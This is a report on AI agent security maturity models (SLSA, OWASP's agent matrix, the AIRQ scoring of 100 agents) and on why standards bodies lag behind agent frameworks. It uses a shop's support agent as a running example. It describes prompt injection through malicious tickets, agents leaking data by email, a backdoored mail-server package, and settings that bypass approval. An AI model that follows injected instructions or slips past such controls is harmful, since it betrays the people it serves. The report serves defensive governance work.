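Four more models followed in May and June 2026, according to Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)*. One, from the training organisation SANS Institute (2026), includes guidance for agents. Another, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, has five levels. Level 3 is the highest level in AIMA but the middle one in the alliance's model, so a supplier's level means little unless the supplier also names the model.

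### SLSA's levels for build integrity

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework from OpenSSF, grades a package instead of an organisation. Its build levels concern provenance, a record of who built the package, how, and from which source code.

| Build level | What the package has | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No guarantees | None |
| 1 | Provenance, which may be unsigned | Against mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
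| 2 | Provenance signed by a hosted build service | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | Provenance from a hardened service that isolates each build and protects the signing key | Against tampering during the build |

An attacker who steals access to the npm account for an email server package could upload a version built on a laptop. A client that accepts only level 2 packages built from the expected repository would reject that version. The check would not catch malicious code already in the repository, because the build service would build that code and sign an accurate record of the build. Even a level 3 package could therefore contain a hidden recipient like the one in the Postmark server.

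The build levels are less useful for other parts of an agent. A skill written only in prose has no build step, so the shop would learn more from a record of who changed SKILL.md. SLSA has a separate source track for such changes. Provenance could in principle describe a training run too, but the shop cannot access its rented model's weights to check them against the record.

### OWASP's matrix for agents

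OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model compares the kind of agent an organisation deploys with how well the organisation governs it. OWASP published the model on 3 June 2026 in a paper on agent security and governance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) lists six deployment tiers:

| Tier | Kind of deployment |
|---|---|
| AT0 | AI tools that employees use without the organisation's knowledge or approval |
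| AT1 | An assistant embedded in a vendor's product and fully controlled by the vendor |
| AT2 | An AI platform that works with the organisation's data but cannot run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | An agent that an employee configures without writing code, and that acts on real data |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges |
| AT5 | A custom agent whose identity, tools and boundaries the organisation controls |

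The second scale has four levels of governance. SBOMs, logging and human approval all become established at Level 2.

| Level | Governance | SBOMs, logging and approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No recognition that agents bring new risks | No AI SBOMs, minimal logging, informal oversight |
| 1 | Pilot projects without defined limits on autonomy | Generic policies, no continuous monitoring, no criteria for referring a decision to a person |
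| 2 | Formal policies and a named owner | AI SBOMs and logging in place, human approval for high-impact decisions, periodic monitoring |
| 3 | Continuous oversight, with rules that software enforces | Live dashboards, and switches that pause an agent's autonomy |

Infosecurity Europe, the conference where OWASP presented the model, also counts six tiers and four levels. But Infosecurity Magazine describes the tiers as continuing to multi-agent and federated systems, and the levels as continuing to adaptive automated enforcement. These have no numbered entries of their own, so the totals depend on whether they count as separate steps.

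A grid combines the two scales. In green cells, governance matches the deployment; in yellow cells, the security team may not see everything the agent does; and in red cells, governance is inadequate. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who co-led the paper, advised organisations not to operate in the red cells. An organisation in a red cell can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are sufficient.

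### The support agent on the matrix

If the shop had started with a simpler assistant that ran on a vendor's platform and drafted answers from the shop's help pages, that assistant would be at AT2. The current agent, which the shop built itself, is at AT5. The colours in this table are an interpretation of the definitions, not OWASP's published verdicts.

| Version | Level 1 governance | Level 2 governance | Level 3 governance |
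|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant (AT2) | Yellow | Green | Green |
| Agent with email and delivery tools (AT5) | Red | Yellow | Green |

The shop is at Level 1 if it runs the agent without written limits or a rule for when staff must step in. That might be tolerable for a drafting assistant, since a person reads each draft before sending it, but with the external tools, the agent can email a stranger before anyone has read the ticket.

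To reach Level 2, the shop would name an owner, keep an AI SBOM and logs, and require approval for high-impact decisions. A monthly review of the logs would count as "periodic" monitoring but might not find leaked messages until weeks after the leak. Fogel argues that monitoring has to work at the agent's speed, which is why the cell is yellow.

The tiers also don't reflect some important changes. If the shop added a refund tool from another company's server, the agent would still be at AT5, although a malicious ticket could then cost the shop money. The shop would also have less control over its tools than the definition of that tier implies, because the other company could change the refund tool. The shop should therefore reassess the agent whenever it adds a tool, even if the tier stays the same.

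Similarly, reducing the agent's autonomy makes it safer without changing its tier. If the shop had staff send every email, the agent would still be a custom agent at AT5. OWASP recommends this kind of restriction when governance is too weak, so an assessor has to consider the agent's actual permissions as well as its cell in the grid.

### How AIRQ scored 100 agents

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) grades finished products. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) scored 100 agents in ten classes, from coding tools to customer service. They chose widely used products to represent each class, so the percentages do not come from a random sample of agents.

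The project describes itself as independent and vendor-neutral. Adversa AI, which leads it, is an AI security company and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Contributors include people from NIST, OWASP, Cisco and CrowdStrike.

Each agent receives three scores, which Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* defines:

- Attack surface (A), from 1 to 10, measures how easily someone could compromise the agent. It combines ten factors, such as outside data, memory and tool execution. Published research or a CVE about the product raises the score.
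- Blast radius (B), also from 1 to 10, measures the damage a compromised agent could do through code execution, files, network access, credentials, autonomous actions and deployment access.
- Defence controls (D), from 0 to 15, add up to three points each for input filtering, isolation, action controls, output filtering and monitoring.

An automated system of AI models collects public evidence and calculates the scores. People review the results it flags and approve the final list. The scores apply to each product's default configuration, so an optional sandbox earns no points. A control's defence score can be at most three with publicly verifiable evidence, two with detailed vendor documentation, and one if its presence is only inferred from the product's design.

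The often-quoted 11% are the agents with A of at least 5 and D of at least 7. Neelou and colleagues call them "Fortified Leaders".

| | Weaker defences (D below 7) | Stronger defences (D at least 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad attack surface (A at least 5) | 40% | 11% |
| Narrow attack surface (A below 5) | 16% | 33% |

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* counts only the top group in its title, but 44% of the agents met the threshold for defence. The other 33% who met it missed the top group because they were harder to attack. Some infrastructure agents fell just short for this reason, even though they scored higher overall than most of the 11%.

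AIRQ gives an attack surface score of at least 4.8, just below the threshold of 5, to any agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send information out. This combination is present in 98% of the agents, and in the shop's agent too. The shop's agent could therefore have excellent defences and still be left out of the 11% because its attack surface score was 0.2 points below the threshold.

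AIRQ also combines the three scores into a single number:

AIRQ score = B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

An agent with A = 6 and B = 6 scores 4.1 with D = 3, 6.0 with D = 7 and 7.4 with D = 10, so better defences raise the score, as expected. But if the developers keep D at 7 and halve the damage a compromised agent could do, from B = 6 to B = 3, the score falls from 6 to 3. That moves the agent from "minimal risk" to "high risk" on AIRQ's recommended scale.

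This is deliberate, because the score measures how much capability an organisation can adopt with matching protection. A more powerful agent therefore scores higher if its protection keeps up. That makes the score a poor guide for the shop, which only needs an agent to answer tickets and would be safer with one that can do less. The report elsewhere recommends valuing a small blast radius, and buyers who want that should compare the three scores separately.

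### Enterprise agents and coding agents

According to Neelou and colleagues, enterprise agents tend to score better because they inherit protections such as role-based access, audit logs and separation between customers from the business software around them. About half of the 11 agents in the top group come from established business platforms. The report finds that almost no agents built from scratch reach this group, though one of the 11 belongs to the least defended class, agents that operate a whole computer.

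Coding agents have access to shells, source code and developers' credentials, but have fewer protections by default. Autonomous coding agents have an average attack surface score of 8.1, compared with 5.6 for interactive coding assistants. AIRQ also gives an agent at most one of three points for action controls if a single setting bypasses approval or users can permanently allow a type of command. Claude Code and Codex both have such options.

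Neelou and colleagues' second explanation is that developers install coding agents themselves, bypassing the company's purchasing checks. This helps explain the danger after installation, since an unreviewed agent may run without single sign-on or network restrictions. The scores describe the product as shipped, so this does not directly explain them, though purchasing checks could affect them indirectly if vendors add controls to satisfy corporate buyers.

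Researchers' attention to coding agents may also explain some of the gap. A product's attack surface score rises with each published attack but doesn't reflect flaws that nobody has looked for. The report itself warns against treating a clean record as a sign of safety.

The ranking of the classes is less reliable than the general pattern. The report places coding agents in one of the two classes with the weakest defences, while Help Net Security ranks them eighth of ten. Adversa AI cautions in its methodology against drawing conclusions from the order of classes, because one unusual product can shift a class's average.

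### What a level proves

A high maturity level is good evidence that an organisation or product has certain practices if someone has checked for them. Self-assessment is weaker evidence because teams can interpret the criteria generously. SAMM's benchmark report also describes how a team can raise a low score by quickly writing a policy or a training course.

Outside assessors do not entirely solve this problem. In SAMM's first benchmark of 30 assessments, third-party scores were consistently higher than self-assessed scores. Teams may have fixed problems after assessing themselves, or prepared for the outside assessment as if it were an audit. The sample was small and mostly large multinationals, so its average of 1.44 out of 3 is probably too high for companies in general. The benchmark had grown to 68 entries by November 2025, according to OWASP SAMM's *From Maturity to Mastery* (2026).

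Averages can also hide a serious gap. If the shop scores a perfect 3 for managing its keys and another 3 for managing its libraries, but 0 for limiting whom its agent can email, it still averages a respectable-looking 2 while the agent can email anyone.

A level can also become outdated. SAMM's developers call it "maturity inflation" when a company starts producing, say, ten times as much software with AI but keeps its old score. The same could happen to the shop if it earned Level 2 with one agent and then deployed ten, all with the same owner and monthly review.

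The thresholds need testing. Adversa AI derived AIRQ's minimum of 7 for adequate defence, an average of 1.4 points per type of control, from the scoring rules, not from data on which agents attackers had compromised. The report's estimate that sandboxing reduces remaining risk about 2.6-fold also comes from the scores and does not measure how many attacks a sandbox stops.

A high maturity level in one area may be a poor guide to the level in another. When they excluded monitoring, Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a vendor's compliance certificates and its agent's other defences. The certificates mostly cover how the company is run, such as how it handles employee access. A buyer who asks only for the supplier's maturity level could wrongly assume that a high level means the agent is well defended.

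The published results from SAMM, BSIMM16 and AIRQ do not show whether organisations at higher maturity levels later suffer fewer breaches. SAMM's benchmark report acknowledges that companies' own metrics rarely show whether security work has reduced real-world risk. A convincing study would follow similar organisations at different levels and count incidents per agent. It would also have to allow for differences in detection, because an organisation without logs may report no incidents only because it never notices them.

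Maturity models are useful for deciding what to do next. In SAMM's benchmark, secrets management scored well, but verification had the lowest average, 1.12, partly because few organisations tune their scanners to reduce false alarms. A company with similar results has a good reason to tune its existing scanner before buying another.

OWASP's matrix can help with priorities in the same way. John Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of OWASP's agent security work, advises organisations to find their most advanced agents, start with the riskiest, and then choose between better controls and tighter limits. A small organisation is unlikely to have staff to watch a live monitoring dashboard, so tighter limits would usually suit it better.

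## Why standards lag behind agent frameworks

OWASP published its maturity model for agents in June 2026, more than three years after developers began building on agent frameworks. Whether that is slow depends on how long standards took for earlier technologies.

### Agents and containers compared

Lag here means the time from a technology's wide release to three milestones: a common list of its risks, an official guide to securing it, and a testable requirement, which an assessor can mark as met or not met. Containers, which package a program with the files it needs and isolate it from the rest of the machine, are a useful comparison. Docker made them popular after its release in 2013.

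| Milestone | Containers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wide release | Docker, March 2013 | LangChain, October 2022 |
| Common risk list | Included in the NIST guide below | OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, December 2025 (3 years 2 months) |
| Official guide | NIST SP 800-190, September 2017 (4 years 6 months) | Joint guidance from six allied agencies, May 2026 (3 years 7 months) |
| Testable requirement | Center for Internet Security's Docker checklist, spring 2015 (about 2 years) | OWASP's AISVS 1.0, available by December 2026 (at most 4 years 2 months) |

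Agents therefore had an official guide 11 months sooner than containers did. That figure depends heavily on the starting point, since the guide came only 18 months after MCP's release. NIST itself has not yet drafted either of its agent overlays, and would have to publish one by April 2027 to match its pace on containers.

The milestones also came in a different order. Agents had a risk list first and testable requirements last, whereas containers had a testable checklist before they had an official guide. This was partly because many container settings are either on or off. For example, an assessor can look up whether a container runs with full access to the machine.

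Two technologies are too few to show what causes a lag. The comparison also doesn't measure the harm done during the lag, which depends on how many people used each technology and for what. And people writing container guidance could build on decades of work on isolating programs, whereas nobody has a dependable way to separate instructions from data in a prompt.

### Frameworks and protocols change quickly

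Detailed rules are hard to write for software whose interfaces keep changing. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) examines bug reports filed between January 2023 and March 2026 for AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT. It compares a sample of 1,000 reports from four of these frameworks with an earlier study of bugs in deep-learning frameworks, which developers use to build and train neural networks. API incompatibility, where a changed interface breaks programs that used to work, accounted for 12.0% of the agent framework bugs and 2.9% of the deep-learning framework bugs.

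These are shares of reported bugs, so they measure the speed of change only indirectly. Deep-learning frameworks have many numerical and data-type bugs that hardly occur in agent frameworks, so all other bugs make up a smaller share of their total. The difference is still large enough to suggest that changing interfaces are a particular problem for people who build agents.

Protocols change too. MCP's authorization rules changed three times in 2025. In July 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, discussed a new protocol for managing sessions between agents. A session lets two programs treat a series of messages as one continuing exchange. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a participant pointed out that the next version of MCP would remove its own sessions, and asked how the new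 protocol and MCP would fit together.

Formal standards take much longer than this. IsecT, a consultancy that follows the ISO security standards, says that preparing and releasing one takes three years or more. An ISO/IEC committee started work on a standard for threats to AI systems in 2022, according to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090*. MCP did not exist at the time. The committee published the standard on 14 October 2026, as recorded in ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026).

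Users' requests also push frameworks to change. Zhu and colleagues found that 18.5% of feature requests sought more flexible ways to organise agents and tasks, while only 3.1% (25 requests) concerned reliability and security. The 3.1% figure probably understates interest in security, since researchers normally report flaws privately. Even so, maintainers who follow their public request lists will spend most of their time on new capabilities and integrations.

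Rapid change is a good explanation for the lack of stable protocol standards but a poor one for the lack of general requirements, which don't have to describe interfaces. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function. That rule would have applied to the shop's email server under every version of MCP. Where details do matter, a checklist can name the version it covers, as the first Docker checklist did.

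### Disagreement over who owns a failure

A requirement has to apply to someone, but maintainers, developers and security researchers already disagree about whether an unsafe default is a flaw in the framework or a mistake by the person who used it. The question of who is responsible also came up at the IETF meeting, where one participant asked whether the proposed work would include a way to record an agent's owner for legal liability.

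Another participant noted that sessions end and credentials expire, so an audit trail may outlast everything that identifies the responsible person. For example, the shop's token names Maria and the support agent, but if Maria left the company and the shop retired the agent, an investigator would need a separate record of who had been responsible. The participant asked whether any group planned to supply such a record.

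Participants at the meeting had no agreed definition of an agent. Several called the term unclear, and one organiser promised a definition in a later draft.

A committee can assign duties without first settling who is to blame, as ETSI did in its standard. The standard divides duties among developers, system operators, data custodians (who control the data and permissions) and end users. One organisation can have several roles. The shop, which built and runs its agent, would be both a developer and a system operator. It would have to assess the risks of outside components, log what the system and its users do, and keep an inventory of its assets and the connections between them.

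If developers identify a threat they cannot resolve, ETSI also requires them to tell the system operators, who must then tell the users. Prompt injection is an obvious candidate for this rule.

The roles are less clear for the maintainer of an agent framework. ETSI defines developers as those who create or adapt an AI model or system, but a framework is a component that other people use to build systems. The standard clearly requires the shop to check the framework before using it, but whether it also requires the maintainer to make the framework's defaults safe is open to interpretation.

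Disagreement over ownership probably affected what the standard could require, though it did not prevent a standard. Duties are easier to agree on for the organisation that runs an agent than for volunteers who publish free software.

### Behaviour that varies between runs

An agent can resist a malicious ticket 99 times and follow it the next time, so passing a test once proves little. A standard needs an agreed way to test such behaviour, and researchers have not supplied one. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found eight benchmark datasets but no standard protocol for using them.

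| Subject of the papers | Number | Share of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly attacks | 47 | 55.3% |
| Mainly defences | 12 | 14.1% |
| Surveys and frameworks | 26 | 30.6% |
| Agents that use tools | 10 | 11.8% |
| Tool misuse and other attacks on an agent's actions | 4 | 4.7% |
| Agents that execute code | 3 | 3.5% |

The first three rows add up to the full set and give the review's main figure, 3.9 attack papers for each defence paper. The other rows overlap with them. Elsewhere the review counts 17 defence studies, which would lower the ratio to 2.8. Either way, someone writing a test for tool misuse would have had few studies to draw on.

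The review stops at the end of 2025, and researchers have since published many tests of agents with real tools, including AgentLens and the attacks on OpenClaw by Pirch and colleagues. Its counts therefore explain the lack of an agreed test by 2025 better than they describe the research available now. They also measure researchers' attention, not how hard it is to write a test.

The results for Progent show why a common test protocol matters. Progent stopped nearly all attacks in its developers' tests but had no measurable effect when another team adapted it to a coding agent. If a standard required a defence to stop 90% of attacks without specifying the test, Progent could pass or fail depending on who assessed it.

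Framework bugs pose a related problem because few of them stop the program. In the sample that Zhu and colleagues compared with an earlier study of deep-learning frameworks, 5.5% of the bugs caused a crash, against 51.4% in the earlier study. In 76.0%, the framework behaved incorrectly, for example by returning a wrong result or none. A test that looks only for crashes would miss most of these bugs, so the tester first has to define the correct result.

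A standard can still set a pass mark for an agent whose behaviour varies, by specifying the number of runs and the highest acceptable failure rate. It can also require tests of the controls around the model, many of which give the same answer every time. For example, an assessor doesn't need a language model to call `send_email` with an address that does not belong to the customer and check that the program refuses the call.

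Standards bodies have begun work on the harder problem of how to evaluate agent security. In December 2025, Study Group 17 of ITU-T, the standards arm of the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union, used *LS/o on initiation of new work item of XSTR.sem-AIA* (2025) to inform other bodies of a new project on evaluation methods.

This explanation accounts for the missing tests of model behaviour better than the other four. It does not explain slow progress on permissions, logs or inventories, because an assessor can check those in much the same way as a container's settings.

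### Overlapping work by many bodies

By June 2026, ITU-T Study Group 17 had 25 projects on agent security, 17 of which it had started at a single meeting that month, according to its *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). One project covers the security of agent orchestration frameworks, and another covers the vulnerabilities of OpenClaw. At the meeting, the group gave none of the 25 final approval, though it advanced a general text on AI security towards approval. It also asked the IETF to prepare a table matching the IETF's work to these projects.

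Even within ITU-T, projects on AI agents use inconsistent terms. *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks* describes a planned ITU-T recommendation to address this, with a target date of the third quarter of 2027.

The IETF has also had trouble coordinating work on communication between agents. In March 2026 it held a session to survey this work, including efforts at the web standards body W3C, the mobile-network body 3GPP and the Linux Foundation, as Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes. At the July meeting, participants voted 154 to 51 in favour of forming a working group, but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38.

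In the same show of hands, 137 people offered to write or review drafts, but only 42 were willing to implement the result. Although these votes were informal and don't bind the IETF, the small number of implementers is a concern because a protocol that few developers implement would not make agents more compatible.

Private and open-source groups are also working on standards. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has published principles for designing secure agents and a paper on MCP that covers 40 threats in 12 categories, according to AI Era's *AI Security Standards in Q1 2026*. The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) took over MCP from Anthropic about a year after MCP's release. In the foundation's first three months, 97 companies joined, according to Nalley (2026) in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*.

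| Body | Current work | Status | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI | EN 304 223, baseline security for AI systems | Published December 2025 | Only those who agree to follow it, for instance in a contract |
| ISO/IEC | 27090, threats to AI systems | Published October 2026 | No, it is guidance |
| IETF | Authentication and authorization of agents | Working group draft | No |
| IETF | Communication between agents | Proposed group, not yet formed in July 2026 | No |
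| CoSAI | MCP threats and design principles | Published | No |
| Agentic AI Foundation | MCP | In wide use, with regular revisions | Not legally, but products must follow it to connect |

National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, but this obligation does not apply to companies. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as support for applying the EU's AI Act, but Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), lists no directive or regulation for it.

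That standard's history also weakens the case against overlapping work. ETSI published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a full European standard eight months later. ETSI could move quickly because it built on an existing British code of practice and consulted other bodies, including ITU-T and ISO/IEC. Documents on the same subject can therefore save work if their writers borrow from one another.

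Some standards only appear to overlap. The IETF's authentication draft covers how an agent proves its identity, while ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks such as data poisoning and model theft, so the shop could use both without conflict. Documents that use different names for the same attack are a bigger problem, because the shop's staff have to work out whether they have already dealt with it. Overlap probably causes more confusion than delay, although the same few experts may have to attend all the meetings.

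### Agents that skip the purchasing review

Large companies often ask suppliers for security certificates before buying software, which gives suppliers a reason to follow a standard. A developer who installs a free framework or coding agent signs no contract, so the maintainers may never receive such a request. Without that demand, they have less reason to help write a standard or pay for an assessment.

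There is little evidence that standards lag because developers install agents themselves. Neelou and colleagues suggest that these installations bypass purchasing checks, and VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* reports a similar warning about personal agents on work devices. Neither source measures how many agents were adopted this way or whether this delayed any standard.

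Like agent frameworks, Docker was free to download, and developers could start using it without going through a purchasing department, yet it had a testable checklist after about two years. A missing purchasing review therefore better explains why companies fail to apply a standard than why the standard is late. ETSI's rules on outside providers, for example, require an assessment of each provider, but they help only if someone at the company knows the agent is in use.

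### The case for waiting

An early standard can lock in a bad design, so a short lag is not always desirable. At the IETF meeting, one participant argued that passing authorization information between agents was very complicated and that nobody had shown how to do it safely. He wanted the IETF to wait for a working example and then fill the gaps. Another preferred to standardise only the minimum that was new about agents.

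MCP's history supports this caution. Its March 2025 rules required each server to issue tokens, but its maintainers abandoned that design after three months. If a formal standards body had adopted those rules, suppliers might have spent years complying with them.

Existing standards can also cover much of what agents need. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying OAuth and the IETF's existing work on identities for running programs instead of inventing new protocols for agents. An IETF working group has adopted the draft. Some people doubt that OAuth is suitable, and one participant at the July meeting mentioned proposals for alternatives. But the draft is also meant to identify gaps, so applying existing standards first should show where they fail.

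ETSI takes a similar approach. *EN 304 223* (2026), a talk at ETSI's October 2026 conference, presented the ETSI standard as a baseline for agentic AI, although the standard does not mention agents. Most of the standard still applies to the shop. For example, it recommends logging changes to system prompts and requires a plan for recovering from incidents.

The rule on permissions shows what a general standard can miss. An assessor might accept a permission to email anyone because the support agent's function is to send email. A standard written for agents could require the shop to limit each message to the customer who wrote the ticket. The shop can set that limit now, but without a standard it would have more trouble demanding the same from a supplier.

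Arnaud Taddei, who chairs ITU-T Study Group 17, argues against waiting. He told ITU that no interoperable model existed for securing agents and that "now is the good moment to do standardization". He warned that companies that wait have only separate solutions from individual providers.

Wide use can also make a design hard to change before any committee standardizes it, so waiting to standardize doesn't keep designs open. Static keys were the easiest choice under MCP's first version, and GitGuardian still found them in public configuration files after MCP had introduced OAuth. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for new agent-to-agent protocols, which few companies depend on yet, and weakest for basic rules on keys and permissions, where the safer practice is already known.
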